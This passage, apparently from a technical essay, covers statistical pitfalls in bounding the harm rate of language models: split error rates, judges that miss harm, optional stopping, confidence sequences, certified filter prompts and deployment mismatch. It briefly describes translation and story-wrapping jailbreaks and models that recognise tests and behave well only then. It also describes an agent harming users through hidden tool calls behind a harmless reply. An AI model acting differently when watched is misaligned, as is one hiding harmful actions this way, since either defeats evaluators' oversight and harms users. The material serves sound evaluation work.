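An evaluator who wants to protect every prompt on a list has to divide the allowed error among the separate bounds, as in the earlier example with 50 prompts. For the 313 requests that Angell and colleagues used, each bound gets an error rate of 0.05/313. After n harmless answers it is then

ln(313/0.05)/n ≈ 8.7/n

instead of 3/n. A bound of 0.001 for each prompt takes about 8,700 clean runs per prompt, or 2.7 million in total.

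Selecting the best result creates the same problem less visibly. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a probability of exactly 0.001 of giving a harmful answer, and releases one that gives 3,000 harmless answers in a row. Each version has a 5% chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one does is 64%. The developer can correct for this by requiring about 6,000 harmless answers in a row from every version. The developer would need fewer runs by choosing a version on the basis of small tests and then giving only that version 3,000 new runs.

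### Harm that the judge misses

An evaluator counts only the answers that the judge flags as harmful. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability p and the judge catches a share s of harmful answers, the probability that an answer is both harmful and flagged is s × p. A test with no flagged answers gives an upper bound only on this product. To get an upper bound on p, the evaluator divides that bound by a lower bound on s.

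Suppose that a judge flagged nothing in 3,000 runs and that, in a separate check, it caught 95 of 100 outputs known to be harmful. There are now two bounds that could be wrong, so the evaluator allows each an error rate of 2.5%. The 3,000 runs show that flagged harm has a probability of at most 0.00123. The separate check shows that the judge catches at least 88.7% of harmful outputs. Then

p ≤ 0.00123/0.887 ≈ 0.0014

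instead of 0.001. If the evaluator had decided beforehand to allow 4% for the runs and 1% for the judge, the bound would be 0.0012.

This small correction is valid only if the 100 known outputs are a random sample of this model's harmful outputs, which they rarely are. Evaluators usually collect such examples where harm is easy to find, for instance from models without safety training, which comply openly. A well-trained model may fail in less obvious ways, such as hiding the dangerous step in a story or adding it after a refusal. If the judge caught only half of these failures, p could be as high as 0.0025 despite the bound of 0.00123 on flagged harm. If it caught a tenth, p could be as high as 0.012, and if it caught none, the test would give no bound.

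Collecting 100 of the two-chain model's own failures would take about 200,000 runs. Someone would also have to recognise the failures, and an evaluator who relied on the judge for this would never see the ones it misses.

People can read a random sample of the answers instead, but the resulting bound is much less precise. If they read 500 unflagged answers and find no harm, the probability of missed harm is at most 0.0074, and adding the 0.00123 for flagged harm gives 0.0086. The 500 human labels alone would give a bound of 0.006. The judge's other labels don't help without some assumption about which answers it misses.

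False alarms are easier to deal with because they make the upper bound too high, not too low. If the judge flagged 30 of the 3,000 answers, the upper bound would be 0.014. People can read 30 answers in an afternoon, and if all of them are harmless, the count of harmful answers returns to zero.

Real judges can disagree far more than in these examples. Nguyen and colleagues also applied eight attacks to three models and scored the results with a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier and a language model. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase list and 2.7% according to the language model. They read 50 selected responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

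The errors go in both directions. For an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, and the language model counted 56. If the cases were independent draws, the classifier's count would give an upper bound of 2%, while the language model's count gives a success rate of 37%. The study has no independent labels to show which was right. In the test with 100 answers per request, the phrase list counted all 50 requests as broken, the classifier 40 and the language model 25, while one person's informal reading gave about 21.

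Some disagreements are about what should count as harm. In Broadwater's test at temperature 0, with 9,000 answers per model, 5.4% of Gemma 3N's answers were harmful, compared with 1.3% of GPT-OSS 20B's. Also counting every failure to refuse raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting gibberish too left Gemma at 19.5% but raised GPT-OSS to 7.8%. Depending on the definition, Gemma's failure rate was between about 2.5 and 11 times that of GPT-OSS.

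### Testing until the result is good

A bound computed for a fixed number of runs is no longer valid if the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop testing. Suppose an evaluator keeps testing until 3,000 harmless answers come in a row and then applies the rule of three to that stretch. A model with a harm probability of exactly 0.001 will produce such a stretch after about 19,000 runs on average, and a model with twice that probability will take about 200,000. With enough runs, any model that sometimes gives harmless answers will pass.

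Stopping when the estimate settles has a similar weakness. Broadwater observed that failure rates became fairly stable after 20 to 50 answers per prompt and suggested that evaluators could stop sampling then. This works for failure rates of several per cent. But if p is 0.001, 50 answers will all be harmless 95% of the time. The estimate then stays at zero, while the upper bound is still 5.8%.

Evaluators who want to look at results as they arrive can use a confidence sequence, which gives an upper bound after every run, with at most a 5% chance that any of these bounds is ever wrong. Suppose a gambler starts with one coin and bets against the claim that the harm probability is some value p₀. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 coins. This is Markov's inequality extended from one moment to the whole series of bets. The evaluator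 can therefore reject p₀ once the gambler holds 20 coins.

The simplest strategy is to stake everything on each answer being harmless. At fair odds, every harmless answer multiplies the stake by 1/(1 − p₀). After n harmless answers the gambler has 20 coins if p₀ is about 3/n, so the rule of three is valid at every point before the first harmful answer. But the gambler loses all the money at the first harmful answer. If that is the 2,000th answer, the bound stays at 0.0015 however many harmless answers follow.

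A more durable strategy divides the money evenly among many gamblers, each of whom bets as if p had a different value between 0 and 1. After 3,000 harmless answers, this gives a bound of 0.0037, almost four times as high as the rule of three, but later evidence can still lower it. If the two-chain model gives 50 harmful answers in 100,000, the bound is 0.00092. This is higher than the 0.00063 an evaluator who had committed to exactly 100,000 runs would get from Clopper-Pearson, because it must remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

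A confidence sequence doesn't help a developer who changes the model in response to the test and then reuses the same prompts. Suppose 1% of a very large set of prompts always lead to harm. A test on 3,000 prompts from the set finds about 30 of these. The developer trains the model to refuse those 30, repeats the test and finds no harm, which appears to give an upper bound of 0.001 on p. If the training didn't change how the model answers the other dangerous prompts, p is still about 0.01, and a new sample of 3,000 prompts would again contain about 30 dangerous ones.

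The remedy is to keep some data away from development. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) study language models used as filters to decide whether to block a request. The developer can't retrain the filter but can rewrite its instructions to let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a limit. The researchers split their labelled requests into three parts, one for writing instructions, one for certifying them and one for a final check. Each of the N candidate instructions has to pass a Clopper-Pearson test with the allowed error divided by N.

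This fails if none of the candidates is good enough, because writing new ones in response to the certification results would bring back the original problem. A second version of the method lets the developer continue but restricts what they learn. The program first computes a bound from the development data, then uses the protected data only to check whether that bound is cautious enough. If it is, the program reports only the development bound. Otherwise, it reports a rounded figure. Each check uses up part of the total error allowance, and the search has to stop when too little is left.

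The filters that Jawad and colleagues certified stayed within the chosen limit in the final check on four collections of attacks. Their theorem assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Attackers who learn how the filter behaves have a strong incentive to break that assumption.

### The tested system and the deployed system

A bound measured at one temperature may not hold at another. In Broadwater's first experiment, the failure rate of Gemma 3N rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main comparison, the failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the rates of the other three models hardly changed. Most of the drop for GPT-OSS must have been in gibberish, since only 1.7% of its answers at temperature 0 were failures of any other kind. A developer therefore can't assume that a lower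 temperature is safer.

Even a slight change to the model can invalidate a bound when reasoning chains are long. Suppose a developer compresses the model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version picks a different token once in 10,000 draws when both versions use the same random numbers. In a chain of 10,000 tokens, the two versions will then diverge 63% of the time. The original model's test does not cover what the compressed version writes after they diverge, so the guaranteed upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.001 to about 0.63. The true probability probably changes much less, but the developer would have to test the compressed version to show it.

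A bound also applies only to the system with the filters and tools used in the test. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful answers during the test, a bound of 0.001 allows a harm probability of 0.1 for anyone who can use the model without the filter. With tools, an agent may call the model many times to complete one task. If it makes 50 calls, each with a harm probability of 0.001, it has up to a 5% chance of causing harm. This limit assumes that the calls resemble the test prompts, which they may not once the agent reads web pages or emails, because strangers can then write part of its prompt.

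More runs don't help if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. Suppose it recognises a share r of test prompts and never does harm when it recognises one. If the probability of harm in ordinary use is p, the probability in the test is (1 − r) × p, so an upper bound of u in the test becomes a bound of u/(1 − r) in use. For r = 0.9, a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.01. For r = 1, a perfect test result is compatible with any behaviour in use. The chain of thought may mention that a prompt looks like a test, but the model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by drawing prompts from real traffic, and developers can keep counting harmful answers after release.

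Harm may also occur before the answer. An agent might delete a customer's files in the middle of its chain and then write a harmless reply. If that happened in 1% of runs, a judge who read only the replies would find no harm, and 3,000 runs would give an upper bound of 0.001, a tenth of the actual rate of damage. In the two-chain example, suppose that the rare chain always includes a harmful tool call. The probability of harm per run is then about 0.001, twice the probability of a harmful answer.

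The fix is to give the judge the whole record, including the chain of thought and every tool call. Angell and colleagues describe how to apply importance sampling to reasoning models with a judge that reads either the answer or the full output, though they tested only models without a chain of thought. The weights are the same in both cases, so the fuller record doesn't complicate the statistics. An outside evaluator who can't see the chain of thought or the tool calls can make claims only about the answers.

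### One bound, stated in full

The figures from the judge example could support the following statement:

> With 95% confidence, version 2.1 of the model causes harm in at most 0.14% of runs on prompts drawn at random from distribution D. We publish the program that generates these prompts. The model ran at temperature 1.0 with web search and without an output filter. Before testing, we committed to 3,000 independent runs, each with a new prompt that nobody had used to train, select or repair the model. The judge read the chain of thought, the tool calls and the answer, applied the published definition of harm and flagged none of the 3,000 records. In a separate check, it caught 95 of 100 harmful records. We assume that it catches this model's own harmful records at least as reliably, and that the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

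Under this bound, a topic that makes up 5% of D could still lead to harm in 2.8% of the runs on that topic. In 1,000 independent runs on prompts from D, the chance of at least one harmful run could be as high as 75%. The bound does not apply to prompts chosen by an attacker, to version 2.2, or to version 2.1 with a code-execution tool added.
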